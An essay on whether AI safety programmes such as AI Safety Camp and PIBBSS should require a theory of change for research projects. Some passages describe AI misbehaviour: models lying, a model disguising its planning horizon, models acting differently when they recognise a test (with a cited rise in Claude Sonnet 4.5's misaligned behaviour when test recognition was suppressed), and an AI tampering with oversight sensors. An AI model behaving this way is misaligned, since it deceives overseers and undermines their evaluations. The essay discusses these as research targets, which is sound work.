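# Requiring a theory of change for AI safety research projects

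## What AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS ask for

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Many people enter the field through short programmes, in which they work on one project for a few months with help from people who already do such research. Besides an interesting question and a workable plan, some of these programmes ask for a theory of change (also called a theory of impact), which states the steps and assumptions that lead from the project's result to a reduction in the risk from AI. The term comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. In the 1990s, evaluators of American community projects, including Carol Weiss, began asking the people in charge to write down why each activity should bring about the next result, so that when a project disappointed, an evaluator could tell which step had failed.

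A theory of change describes what would happen after a project succeeds, which distinguishes it from the other things applicants write down. Take a team that wants to build a detector for lies told by a language model. Its research plan covers collecting examples, training the detector and writing up the results. A statement of motivation explains why the applicants worry about deceptive AI, and a forecast estimates the chance that the detector will work. The theory of change might be that a company runs the working detector on a new model before release, the detector flags the model, and the company holds it back. That chain can be sound even if the detector will probably fail, but it can also be worthless when every experiment succeeds, for instance if no company would ever run the test.

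AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online programme of about three months in which teams work on projects that their leads propose. It asks for a theory of change before it accepts a project. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, has asked fellows for one after admitting them. The organisation behind the fellowship is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

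### From draft to decision at AI Safety Camp

For its 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp invited people with a project idea and some relevant experience to apply as project leads. Project leads, called "research leads" in earlier editions, propose a project, recruit its team and run it. Applicants did not need an original idea, but they had to understand the idea and know why it was worth working on. They had to submit a draft on the camp's template by 28 September 2025, though it could be rough.

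Each applicant then refined their proposal with the organiser whose ideas best matched the project, mainly through comments in the document. The camp also asked former leads and a handful of other trusted people for feedback, and it guaranteed at least one one-on-one call about the proposal to everyone who applied on time. Refined proposals were due on 19 October, and the organisers judged only those.

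So a first draft with a poor theory of change, or none, did not count against the applicant. Applicants had three weeks to repair it (four in each of the two previous editions), with help from someone who had read many others. The camp is filtering for something like the ability to give, after some coaching, an account that it finds plausible. This is much more forgiving than judging the application form alone, but coaching applicants is a lot of work. The yearly timetable in AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* sets aside the whole of October for it, and the ninth edition, in early 2024, had 159 participants and a staff of two.

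The organisers judge a refined proposal on four criteria:

- the theory of change;
- the plan and its fit with the camp, meaning mostly whether a remote team can do the work in three months (the call suggests that very ambitious applicants carve out a smaller sub-goal);
- downside risk, and what the applicant will do about it;
- the lead, who needs the skills and commitment to see the project through and must put in at least ten hours a week.

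The call has an explicit rejection rule only for downside risk. The organisers turn down a project if they think it will advance AI capabilities more than safety. The call sets no such rule for the theory of change and gives no weights to any of the four. In practice, projects still need a theory of change to be accepted, and Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, has defended the requirement as a filter. The website for AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, held in 2026, told prospective team members that all of its projects had "a plausible theory of change, under some reasonable assumptions".

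The word "some" matters in that sentence. On the same website, the camp describes the range of views reflected in its 27 public projects, from the belief that aligning an AI with somebody's wishes is not too hard to the belief that fully autonomous AI can never stay safe and that nobody should build it. Another view is that the field has no idea what it is doing and should do some basic research. Accepted projects can therefore rest on contradictory assumptions. The organisers leave visitors to decide which projects they believe in, so the theory of change has readers besides the organisers. The camp publishes the final plans and, in its template, tells leads to write for the people who might join their team.

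### The wording of the question

AI Safety Camp's question has barely changed in three years. In the call for the 2024 edition, the organisers Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen put it under the heading "Theory of impact". They asked how the project was relevant to "reducing large-scale risks of AI development and deployment", and then asked, "If your project succeeds, can you tell us how this makes the world safer?" For 2025, the camp changed the heading to "Theory of change" and asked about relevance "for AI Safety", with no mention of large-scale risks. The closing question stayed the same. The 2026 call repeats the 2025 wording exactly. Both still open with "What is the theory of impact of your project?" under the new heading, so the camp evidently uses the two terms interchangeably.

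The 2025 revision slightly broadened the outcome that projects must contribute to. For example, a project in the 2026 edition on the emotional risks of chatbots and companion apps fits more comfortably under "AI Safety" than under "large-scale risks". The revision kept the closing question, which is the demanding part. Applicants answer it on the assumption that their project succeeds, so they don't have to argue that success is likely. The question is also about the world, so "researchers will understand language models better" is at most a partial answer.

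AI Safety Camp also asks about theory of change in its proposal template for project leads, which offers a list of prompts. The first prompt asks how the project's success would help reduce risk from AGI or TAI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and TAI is transformative AI, a system that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) The second asks what has to be true of AGI, human society or both for the project to have a realistic chance of reducing risk that way. Other prompts cover the project's steps, its backup plan, and its most and least ambitious versions. A separate section covers downside risk, meaning ways the project might leave the world worse off rather than merely fail.

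These prompts are all for leads who are "unsure what to write", and leads don't have to answer each one. They do have to satisfy the organisers about the theory of change, because it is one of the criteria, but they can leave the assumptions behind it unwritten unless an organiser raises them in a comment or on the call.

This may be changing. In its funding appeal for the twelfth edition, planned for 2027, AI Safety Camp said it intended to include "more rigorous evaluation of research assumptions" in the application process. The calls for 2024, 2025 and 2026 all predate that announcement. The twelfth edition is going ahead. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists team applications as open from 13 to 29 November 2026, after the organisers have chosen the projects.

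### One chain, link by link

The template points applicants to four accepted projects from the 2024 edition as examples to follow. One of them, TinyEvals, is about how language models come to speak coherent English, and judging by its title alone, it could seem motivated only by curiosity. So could a project by Justin Shenk in the list AI Safety Camp published for 2026. Shenk wants to know whether one can detect when a large language model is "thinking" on strategic timescales. A model may answer immediately or work through a scenario that spans years, and Shenk says no methods exist for telling what span of time its reasoning covers. The project aims to develop such methods, focusing particularly on the moment when a model shifts into long-term planning.

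A cognitive scientist might do this for its own sake. Shenk gives two reasons why it bears on safety. Models may acquire strategic reasoning before anyone is able to detect it, and a model that plans over decades carries different risks from one that optimises for the immediate outcome. Written out in full, with the steps that a short summary leaves implicit, the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. The team finds a method that infers the span of time a model's reasoning covers.
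2. The method goes on working with stronger models, and with prompts unlike those the team used to develop it.
3. It picks up long-term strategic planning before people would have noticed it from the model's behaviour.
4. Long-term planning, as the method measures it, is a good sign of danger. **(Weakest link.)**
5. Developers or outside testers use the method, and when it raises an alarm they investigate the model or restrict what it can do.
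6. Fewer models with dangerous long-term plans reach a position where they can carry them out.

Shenk's summary supplies links 1, 3 and 4. Link 4 is a problem because harmless work also has long horizons. A model that helps a couple plan their pensions reasons over thirty years, and so does one that compares climate policies. If the alarm goes off for these as well as for a model scheming to gain influence, a developer learns little from it. Some of the harms that people fear from AI, such as cyberattacks, don't require a long horizon.

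Link 4 is specific to this project, and the team can test it fairly easily by running the method on a batch of harmless long-range tasks and checking whether anything separates them from the worrying ones. A research plan for link 1 alone could easily leave that experiment out. One could argue for link 5 instead, since a part-time team has no control over what AI companies do, but the same is true of almost every project on the list, and the team can do little about it in three months.

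The template also has a prompt about assumptions. The chain's assumptions about AI are that dangerous systems will be similar enough to today's language models for the method to work on them, and that a system cannot easily disguise how far ahead it plans. Its assumption about society is that someone with the power to restrict a model is paying attention to the alarm.

Other leads in the same edition describe their chains much more briefly. One project aims to let social scientists and other outside experts run safety evaluations, the tests that developers use to look for dangerous abilities or tendencies in a model. Its lead uses arrows to link easier access to broader participation, then to more mature evaluations, better safety decisions and finally lower risk. Joel Christoph, whose project simulates a market in permits for large training runs, gives his chain in one sentence: better market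 design makes limits on computing power easier to enforce, which lowers the pressure towards unsafe scaling. Both leads name the stages but give almost no argument for them. The summary of a project to start a YouTube channel about losing control of AI lists only outputs as goals, namely 1,000 subscribers and a process that can sustain the channel, with no explanation of how gaining subscribers would make the world safer.

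Every full plan for an AI Safety Camp project includes an intended output and a theory of change specific to the project, as the camp explains in an account of how it is supposed to do good itself. In the same account, the camp says it expects the direct outputs of projects to matter less than the lessons people learn and the connections they make, because teams have only three months of part-time work and spend some of it getting to know each other. The first criterion for acceptance therefore concerns what the camp expects to be the smaller part of its own effect. The criterion can still be useful, since working out a theory of change may well be one of the lessons. But the camp could be doing a lot of good even if most of its projects' theories of change turned out to be wrong.

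### PIBBSS asks after admission

*Retrospective*, a review of the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship by its organisers, Nora and Dusan, describes the programme as "centrally a talent intervention". It pairs researchers, who typically have a doctorate or are close to one, with mentors from AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2023 it had 18 fellows and 11 mentors and ran from June to September.

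That year the organisers began asking each fellow for three project reports, at the start, middle and end. Each report set out the research goal, the plan, the theory of change, a pre-mortem (imagining that the project has failed and working out what might have caused it) and the progress so far. The reports were meant to give the work structure and hold fellows to account. A fellow whose first report had a shaky theory of change already had a place, and could write a better one in the next report some weeks later, whereas an AISC applicant has until the October deadline to fix theirs.

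The fellowship's application process reflects this. For the winter 2026 round, which runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, PIBBSS first asked for a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and optional work samples. Applicants did not need a project. Those who passed this stage went on to three stages of interviews, in which they discussed their interests, developed a proposal and found a mentor. PIBBSS therefore sees some kind of project before making its final decisions, but it has helped shape that project from the beginning, and its announcement lists no theory-of-change criterion at any stage. In 2023, the organisers let a few fellows work without a mentor, but only when they were excited about the research direction and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone.

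Nora and Dusan call the reports very helpful and say they increased both the amount and the quality of the fellows' research. They were also considerably more excited about the results than they had been the year before. This is thin evidence for requiring a theory of change, partly because the people who judged the work to be better had also designed the reports. There were also other differences between the two years, any of which could have produced better work without the reports. The 2023 fellows spent six weeks together in a new residency in Prague, prepared for a new closing symposium, and had on average about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows. The organisers also say they were paying more attention to research output.

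Even if the reports deserve the credit, the theory of change was only one of their five headings, and a deadline for showing some progress might have helped as much. One fellow told the organisers of becoming more intentional about spelling out the theory of change for their research, but attributed this to a concrete project, a taste of full-time alignment work and a community of other researchers, and did not mention the reports.

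The 2024 fellowship does little to settle the matter. PIBBSS kept "structured reporting throughout", but it is unclear whether the reports still included a section on theory of change. The fellows were again more senior and their research again more polished, and this time the organisers attributed the polish to the fellows' seniority.

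## The case for requiring one

In early 2024, AI Safety Camp was running its ninth edition without funding, and the organisers warned that it might be the last. In the online discussion that followed, Linda Linsefors, then an organiser, explained how she chose projects. She and Remmelt Ellen had divided the projects between them. Ellen, who believes that nobody can make AGI safe, reviewed those that aimed to restrict AI development. Linsefors reviewed those under "Everything else" in the camp's call, which turned out to be most of them. Each could accept a project without the other's agreement.

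Linsefors accepted a project if it had a reasonable plan, a downside risk that was not too large, and a theory of change "under some reasonable and self consistent assumptions". She filtered hard only for the theory of change. Leads had to have thought about AI risk and why their plan could make a difference, and she talked this through with every lead in her stream.

Linsefors did not require project leads to share her assumptions. She thought that alignment was probably possible, but that solving it would take more time than the field had. A lead who thought it impossible could still get a project past her if the project made sense on that view. Requiring self-consistency would rule out a project whose lead argues that dangerous AI will arrive within three years, and then proposes a ten-year programme to train regulators. The forecast and the programme are each defensible, but if the forecast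 is right, the programme won't have time to help.

### A hard filter and "lets try everything"

Linsefors called her approach to choosing projects "lets try everything", which seems at odds with a hard filter. She explained that she had tried many parts of the field, started more research projects than she finished, and changed her mind often enough to be very unsure whose perspective was correct. She also saw a significant chance that the solution to alignment is something nobody has thought of yet. If so, organisers who accept only ideas they already believe in will probably reject it. She thought intellectual exploration only works when people follow their own ideas without top-down curation.

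An organiser with these views can use a theory of change to check whether a project's lead has reasoned, on the lead's own assumptions, from the project to a safer world. The organiser can turn down leads who haven't, without first deciding which research agenda is right. The resulting projects are varied. The tenth edition of AI Safety Camp included one team formalising an argument that nobody can contain AGI, and another exploring how thinking of language models as simulators would affect alignment.

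Somebody still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable, so some curation remains. Linsefors has unusually broad views on this, and an organiser with narrower views could apply the same rule and reject most of what she accepted.

Passing Linsefors's filter is also weak evidence that a project is promising. In the same discussion, an evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for earlier camps, recalled assessing the project leads for what he thought was the 2023 edition. He was unexcited about almost all of the research directions. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, but in the end recommended against funding the camp. Linsefors could reply that she never set out to pick the projects an expert would pick. The camp does reject some proposals. For one edition, an AI Safety Camp organiser gave feedback on 31 and accepted 19, though those totals don't show how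 many of the others lacked a theory of change and how many had an unworkable plan.

Linsefors later gave another reason for the requirement. She wrote that the camp insists on every project aiming for real impact as much to help people learn by doing as for what the projects produce. She thought people learn some AI safety skills only by trying to achieve something. A team that practises on a toy problem learns to run experiments, but gets no practice at working out which ones are worth running.

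In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent alignment researcher who interviewed participants and mentors from earlier editions also attributed most of the camp's value to things other than research output. He put about 15% of the value in output, 35% in letting people test whether the work suits them, and 30% in letting them show their skills to future employers. The camp's programme coordinator agreed with these rough weights for the first five editions, but added that he and other past organisers believed people make real progress towards contributing to the field by seriously attempting rigorous research together. On this view, a project has to aim at something that matters, even if most of the benefit comes from the attempt.

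This seems like a good reason to make participants write a theory of change. It is a weaker reason to reject people who can't produce one, since they presumably have the most to learn. If learning were the only goal, programs could just as sensibly ask for one after admission, as PIBBSS did in 2023. AI Safety Camp partly addresses this worry by coaching applicants before the deadline.

### The argument from drift

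Other people have given reasons to worry about what researchers work on when nobody asks them for a theory of change. They were not defending an admission rule, but one can put their points together into an argument for having one:

1. Researchers gravitate towards problems that are tractable, publishable or interesting.
2. Those problems often differ from the ones whose solution would reduce the risk from AI.
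3. Writing down the chain from result to reduced risk exposes the gap early, while changing the project is still cheap.

There is decent evidence that academic incentives influence safety researchers. PIBBSS reported after its first fellowship, in 2022, that its 20 fellows had sometimes aimed for something like an academic paper when a forum post would have got the idea out sooner. The organisers suspected that academic incentives were part of the reason. Many fellows came from universities, where a paper helps someone get the next job and a forum post usually doesn't. As a result, fewer ideas reached other researchers during the twelve-week fellowship, so fewer people could criticise or improve them.

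The organisers added that outside incentives can also influence a project's topic and scope, which bears more directly on the case for requiring a theory of change. But they raised this only as a general possibility, whereas they had seen the preference for papers across the cohort. A paper that comes out late can still address an important question. The organisers planned to take more care over admitting people with conflicting incentives and to encourage fellows to release intermediate results.

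In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth describes how a field could drift towards easy problems even if everybody in it chose problems for good reasons. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months in a programme such as AI Safety Camp. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people left are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

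Wentworth thinks this has already happened to most of AI safety. He starts from that claim and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and many people reject it. One later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth complains about is sensible prioritisation, because it's reasonable to work where progress is possible. Wentworth grants that the selection effect he describes is compatible with the easy problems being the right ones. So the effect is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much the easy problems differ from the useful ones. The case for a requirement can still hold, since it only needs some newcomers to be heading for projects that wouldn't help.

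The clearest example is a team's account of its own work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network by studying what happens inside it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on reverse-engineering networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, in the hope that people can recognise what each feature stands for. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the original activity using a limited number of features, and its scores improved. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could say how useful a smaller error was or how small it had to be.

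The team learned more once it tried to put autoencoders to use. For example, it had expected detectors built from autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary detectors, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders did prove good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team concluded that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it, and cut back its own work on it.

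The DeepMind team now starts its focused projects with a theory of change. It uses this to pick a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI, and then a proxy task that researchers can test on today's models to check their progress. In one example, the theory of change is that people need to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are. The North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when they know they are being tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers at Anthropic had done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when they interfered with its ability to recognise tests. The DeepMind team still does exploratory work, but usually tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working.

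In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team also admits to the kind of attraction the argument describes: a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques, often at the expense of simple ones that work. This is one team's account of one subfield, written to persuade others to follow the team, but it does show capable people who cared about AI risk spending months improving a number whose connection to safety they couldn't explain.

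### Does writing it down expose the gap?

The claim that writing down the chain exposes the gap early has the least support of the three, and the DeepMind case supports it less than it first appears to. The team already had at least a rough theory of change for its work on autoencoders. It hoped the technique would lead to an interpretable account of any activity inside a model, which would make much of interpretability far easier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, Neel Nanda (2025) said the field had become anchored on narrow theories of change, such as fully reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception. A project lead could have written either theory on AI Safety Camp's template and probably had the project accepted. By Nanda's account, he learned little in the first half of 2024, and things improved when the team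 began testing the technique on concrete tasks.

The team, or a sceptical organiser, could have asked on the first day, without running an experiment, how small the reconstruction error must be before anyone can use the result. But it's unclear whether the researchers would have changed course without the disappointing results. In January 2024 they could have given the good answer that they didn't know yet and were doing the research to find out.

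At least one anecdote supports the other side. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* describes a presentation on interpretability, given after the writer's own talk on the risks from AI, at which somebody asked, "what's the point of doing this?" The speaker went through several well-known techniques and struggled to say what some of them were for. The question took seconds to ask, and it prompted a long critique of the usual justifications for interpretability. Because it came from a listener, it was more like Linsefors's conversations with leads than like filling in a form alone.

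Wentworth gives a reason to expect the written version to fail. He imagines a third researcher, Carol, who starts on eliciting latent knowledge and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and turns back to something easier. She justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by telling herself that an easier version of the problem will bring useful marginal progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks someone talked out of one rationalisation will quickly find another.

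Both of Carol's justifications would look fine in an application. Many researchers have serious reasons for planning to use near-term systems to solve the harder problems, so an organiser can't tell from the document whether Carol believes in that plan or merely finds it convenient. The requirement wouldn't help Alice either, because she already had an excellent theory of change and left because she was making no progress. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, who he thinks can see a way into the hard problems.

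The requirement probably works much more reliably on people who have never thought about the question than on people who have talked themselves into an answer. That may be enough for a programme full of newcomers, because asking takes little time. In AI Safety Camp's 2024 edition, team members had to put in at least five hours a week for about fifteen weeks, so a team of four would spend at least 300 hours on its project. If the lead and the organiser together spend ten hours on the theory of change, the requirement is worth that time if it turns one project in thirty from useless to useful. Nobody knows whether it does that well. The camp could get some idea by recording how many leads change their project, rather than just its description, between the first draft and the final proposal.

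### Readers and downside risks

A theory of change can be useful even if it never changes the lead's mind, because other people read it. Linsefors considered the objection that a camp that accepts anything that "seems worth a try" will waste participants' time on bad projects. She answered that participants are adults, and that the camp tries to tell them what to expect and requires each plan to include enough information for them to decide whether to join. One participant in an earlier edition had told her they regretted taking part because they could have learned more elsewhere. She took that seriously, although she regularly met others who found the camp very useful.

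Someone who expects alignment to prove impossible can use a project's theory of change to avoid spending three months on work that only matters if alignment is possible. In *Projects I would like to see possibly at AI Safety Camp*, written before the camp's ninth edition, Linsefors wrote that some disagreements about alignment probably come from people aiming at different outcomes without saying so. She wanted someone to map these aims before anyone argued over who was right. She liked the variety of aims and thought keeping options open was probably good for humanity.

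Some theorists want the same openness about their own work. *How theory can help AI safety* discusses agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent, and concedes that it is hard to trace how a paper on category theory would change the code that programmers at OpenAI write. It still argues that researchers in the area need at least some story of how their work leads to an application, and that they should share their reasons so that people can coordinate. Newcomers choosing a team can use those reasons to see whether a project rests on an assumption they reject, but they may be no better than the project's lead at noticing a missing step.

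Organisers need a project's theory of change to apply the camp's rule against projects that would do more for AI capabilities than for safety. They can't make that comparison without some idea of how much the project would help safety.

Interpretability research shows why a theory of change matters. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field against the charge that it has contributed little to progress in AI. One of its examples is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. That discovery led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to the architecture behind most language models. This contribution to AI progress supports the case that interpretability is useful, but an organiser at a safety programme has to count it as a possible harm.

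If a lead's theory of change says only that "we will understand models better", the organiser cannot tell whether the result will be used more for safety or for building stronger models. If the lead says that developers will use the result to decide whether to hold back a dangerous model, the organiser can weigh that use against the result's value to people building stronger models. The organiser can then suggest changes, such as publishing the test but withholding a finding that would mainly help with training.

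## The case against, and the replies

### Research whose use nobody can see yet

A theory of change begins with a project's result, but in exploratory research, which people start because a question looks promising, nobody yet knows what the result will be or who will want it. Newton, for example, could hardly have listed the uses of his mechanics before he worked it out. A programme that turns away everyone who can't predict this will end up with projects whose uses were already clear, and these may be the less important ones.

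Richard Ngo, who has worked on safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a related argument in *Defining alignment research* (2024). He says research is very difficult to categorise by its impacts, because great research often links several subfields in ways that become apparent only as the work goes on. For example, early physicists studied the motions of the stars and found laws that apply to everything on Earth, and Darwin studied barnacles and finches and found principles that govern all life. Ngo was criticising the habit of sorting research into "alignment" and "capabilities" by its effects, not any programme's admission rule. But a theory of change requires the same kind of forecast, and AI Safety Camp asks newcomers to make one.

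Ngo prefers to judge research by whether it deals with the worst a model might do rather than its average performance, and whether it aims at scientific understanding, especially of how models work internally. An organiser could apply both tests without asking for a chain of steps. However, the tests amount to a theory of change that Ngo has worked out on everyone's behalf. They make sense if the main danger is rare, hidden misbehaviour in systems that people don't understand. A lead who thinks the main danger is companies racing each other would fail them, and so would most of the camp's projects on restricting AI.

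Apparent relevance has misled AI safety researchers before. For years, they put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards, because it seemed more general and more obviously relevant to advanced AI agents than supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. But progress was harder in reinforcement learning, and safety work on supervised learning started later than it should have. This is better evidence than the examples of Newton and Darwin, because arguments that cite such successes seldom mention people whose curiosity led nowhere.

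Another winner is Galileo, whom David Bau, the head of an interpretability lab, used as his example in a talk to other interpretability researchers. According to *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass in 1609, built his own and soon improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed the Venetian Senate ships that were fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, since Galileo had long wrestled with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, and edited the post to explain that Copernicus had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth goes round the Sun, and that Galileo found the idea compelling.

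The corrected story about Galileo suggests a reply to the objection. He couldn't have told the Senate how looking at Jupiter would help Venice, but he could have said which question he hoped to settle and who was arguing about it. An exploratory project can likewise name the confusion it would remove and the people who would use the answer.

Suppose a team wants to know why a chatbot's character drifts in long conversations but can't say what the explanation will be good for. The team can still point out that nobody knows whether the model's aims are changing or it is only copying the tone of the chat, and that people who design safety tests need to know this to decide how long a test conversation should be. It can also list a few candidate theories of change. The answer might lead to longer tests, a change in training, or a warning sign for developers to monitor. Halfway through, the team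 can cross out the candidates that no longer look likely.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team does something similar when it explores. It starts in a setting that looks useful from several points of view, and only later looks for a proxy task to validate what it found. The team accepts that its short deadlines for exploration might cause it to miss some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much weight to give this risk. It still recommends short deadlines because it thinks researchers' tastes already lead them to do too much curiosity-driven work.

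The reply works only if organisers accept incomplete theories of change. AI Safety Camp asks how success would make the world safer, and the chatbot team has answered perhaps half of that question. Leaving the other half unanswered is also risky, because people who can't foresee a project's uses can't foresee its harms either. Several of Ngo's examples of research with unexpected or mixed effects fit this pattern. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF made language models more capable as well as more obedient.

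### Diffuse effects

Some work reduces risk without preventing any accident that anyone could name. Its effect is diffuse, working through many indirect causes such as a field's culture or general understanding. A lie detector that leads a company to hold back a dangerous model, by contrast, has a direct effect.

Diffuse effects are familiar in public health. Avoiding cigarettes is a good way to avoid cancer, even though many smokers never get cancer and some who do would have got it anyway. Fewer children die as countries get richer, but it is usually impossible to identify a particular child saved by economic growth. An official who funded only measures with a short, identifiable causal chain to each life saved would neglect both smoking prevention and economic growth.

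In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call it "simplistic" to require that all safety work reduce risk directly. They draw on hazard analysis, the study of how things go wrong in dangerous systems such as chemical plants and aircraft. Older methods traced an accident back through a sequence of events to a root cause, but real systems have feedback loops and several causes acting at once, so modern methods examine how various factors contributed. In AI, these factors include the cost of adding a safety feature, the resources of safety teams, pressure to release products quickly, and alarm fatigue, which sets in when operators have seen so many warnings that they start ignoring them. They quote the engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers safety culture the most important factor.

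Someone who makes a safety feature cheaper can't name the disaster this will prevent, because that depends on what many companies decide later. AI Safety Camp would itself fail a strict requirement to show direct effects, because it relies more on the lessons people learn and the connections they make than on what the projects produce.

In public health, though, statistics make up for the missing chain, because researchers can compare thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers. AI researchers have no similar set of worlds with good and bad safety cultures to compare, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record the result. Claims about diffuse effects in AI therefore rest largely on what has helped in other industries. They are also easy to make, since almost any project could be said to improve the field's understanding. A project drifts from its purpose more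 easily when the connection between the two is loose.

So organisers have good reason to keep asking for a theory of change, but they can ask about diffuse effects too. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a form that does this, the x-risk sheet. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Researchers fill it in for a paper. It has fifteen questions, of which seven need a written answer:

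- How is the work intended to reduce existential risk from advanced AI?
- If it does so directly, which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes does it affect?
- If it does so diffusely, which contributing factors does it affect?
- In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life or, failing that, be highly beneficial?
- How does it improve safety more than general capabilities?
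- How might it hasten capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
- What else about the work and existential risk is worth mentioning?

The other eight items are checkboxes, mostly for warning signs. One is for findings that rest on strong theoretical assumptions or that nobody has shown on leading models. Another is for methods that make a model less capable or less profitable, since companies under competitive pressure may not use them unless regulators require it. No single answer determines whether the work is relevant to existential risk.

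Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in sheets for five papers. One of these papers introduced a form of adversarial training, which makes a network more robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. Under direct effects, they list the danger that a powerful AI will exploit flaws in the objective it was given. Under diffuse effects, they list layered defences, cheaper safety features, sturdier monitoring tools, and a better safety culture, because the paper gave the field something to measure. They also tick the box about competitive pressure, because the method makes models less accurate and more expensive to train, and most deployed image classifiers don't use it.

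The answer on diffuse effects is only a list of factors, and only the item on safety culture has much of a reason attached. An organiser could fairly ask how the project would affect each factor and what early sign would show that it was working. For safety culture, the sign might be other researchers starting to compare their methods with this one. They did, and the method became a common baseline. AI Safety Camp could get most of the benefit by adding one prompt to its template asking for these details.

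### Stories written after the choice

The sheet for adversarial training also shows how easily people can supply a theory of change after the fact. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote it for a paper that other researchers had published years earlier. It is a reasonable case for the work but not evidence of why those researchers did it. A project lead can also write one for a project they had already chosen because it was fun or would look good to an employer.

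Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that justifying work by its theory of change has done serious damage. The future could go in so many ways that almost anyone can find a scenario in which their preferred work helps, and money, prestige or a strong wish to have an impact then leads them to focus on it. In 2021, for example, a team at OpenAI was building WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web. Ngo remembers a colleague presenting it as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT later inherited much of WebGPT's code, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

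This is one participant's account, and some of the people he criticises have defended their work from that period. Ngo also admits that it's hard to know why any given person endorsed an argument. But he includes himself in the criticism, saying that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Others have noticed something similar in more academic work. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* holds that a reasonable understanding of AI will need more theory, but it describes some theoretical projects as at best "a thin excuse" for scientists to get AI money for their hobbyhorses.

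Requiring a theory of change could make things worse. A project lead who writes "I find this question fascinating and I don't know where it leads" will look weak next to one who tells a fluent story, and may learn to tell one too.

One reply is that a theory of change can be sound even if the project lead chose the project out of curiosity and came up with the theory later. But people who badly want a use for their project will stop looking once they find something that sounds like one, so the theory has to be written down for somebody else to check.

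The case for WebGPT, as Ngo remembers it, has a gap that an outsider could have found quickly. A model that can look things up will get more facts right, but it can still lie about them. Hendrycks and Mazeika make this distinction by dividing truthfulness into accuracy, honesty and calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants). They recommend that safety researchers work on honesty and calibration, because improving accuracy clearly advances general capabilities. If an organiser had raised this, the project's lead would have had to find a better argument or change the project.

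Other assumptions can be checked later. Ngo proposes that people state the cruxes of their decisions, meaning the beliefs that would change the decision if they proved false. They should then admit when events disprove a crux, and say so publicly if they change their cruxes. He thinks this works better for individuals than for groups, because no one in particular has to answer for a group's statement. AI Safety Camp already publishes its final plans, so it could write to each lead a year later and ask which assumptions had failed. By then it will be possible to test an assumption like "outside evaluators will want to use this", though mostly not assumptions about AGI.

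None of this helps if organisers are too polite to criticise projects. Ngo blames much of what went wrong on people who cared about alignment but were unwilling to criticise one another, especially anyone powerful. An organiser at a small camp has less to fear from criticising a newcomer than an OpenAI employee has from criticising the chief executive, so the reply is more promising for AI Safety Camp than for the field as a whole.

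### Who knows what to write

Linsefors has also described the requirement as a grant applicant. She finds it really hard to explain a theory of change in 500 words without knowing who will read it. Applicants have to guess what to cut, which is easier the better they know the reader.

Linsefors quoted a description of applicants to a small-grants programme who used almost all their space to explain why an obviously bad thing was bad. They might write five paragraphs about depression, then a sentence or two about the web app that was supposed to help. She hadn't done exactly this, but she was pretty sure she had made the equivalent mistake one level up, because she didn't know what was obvious to the evaluator.

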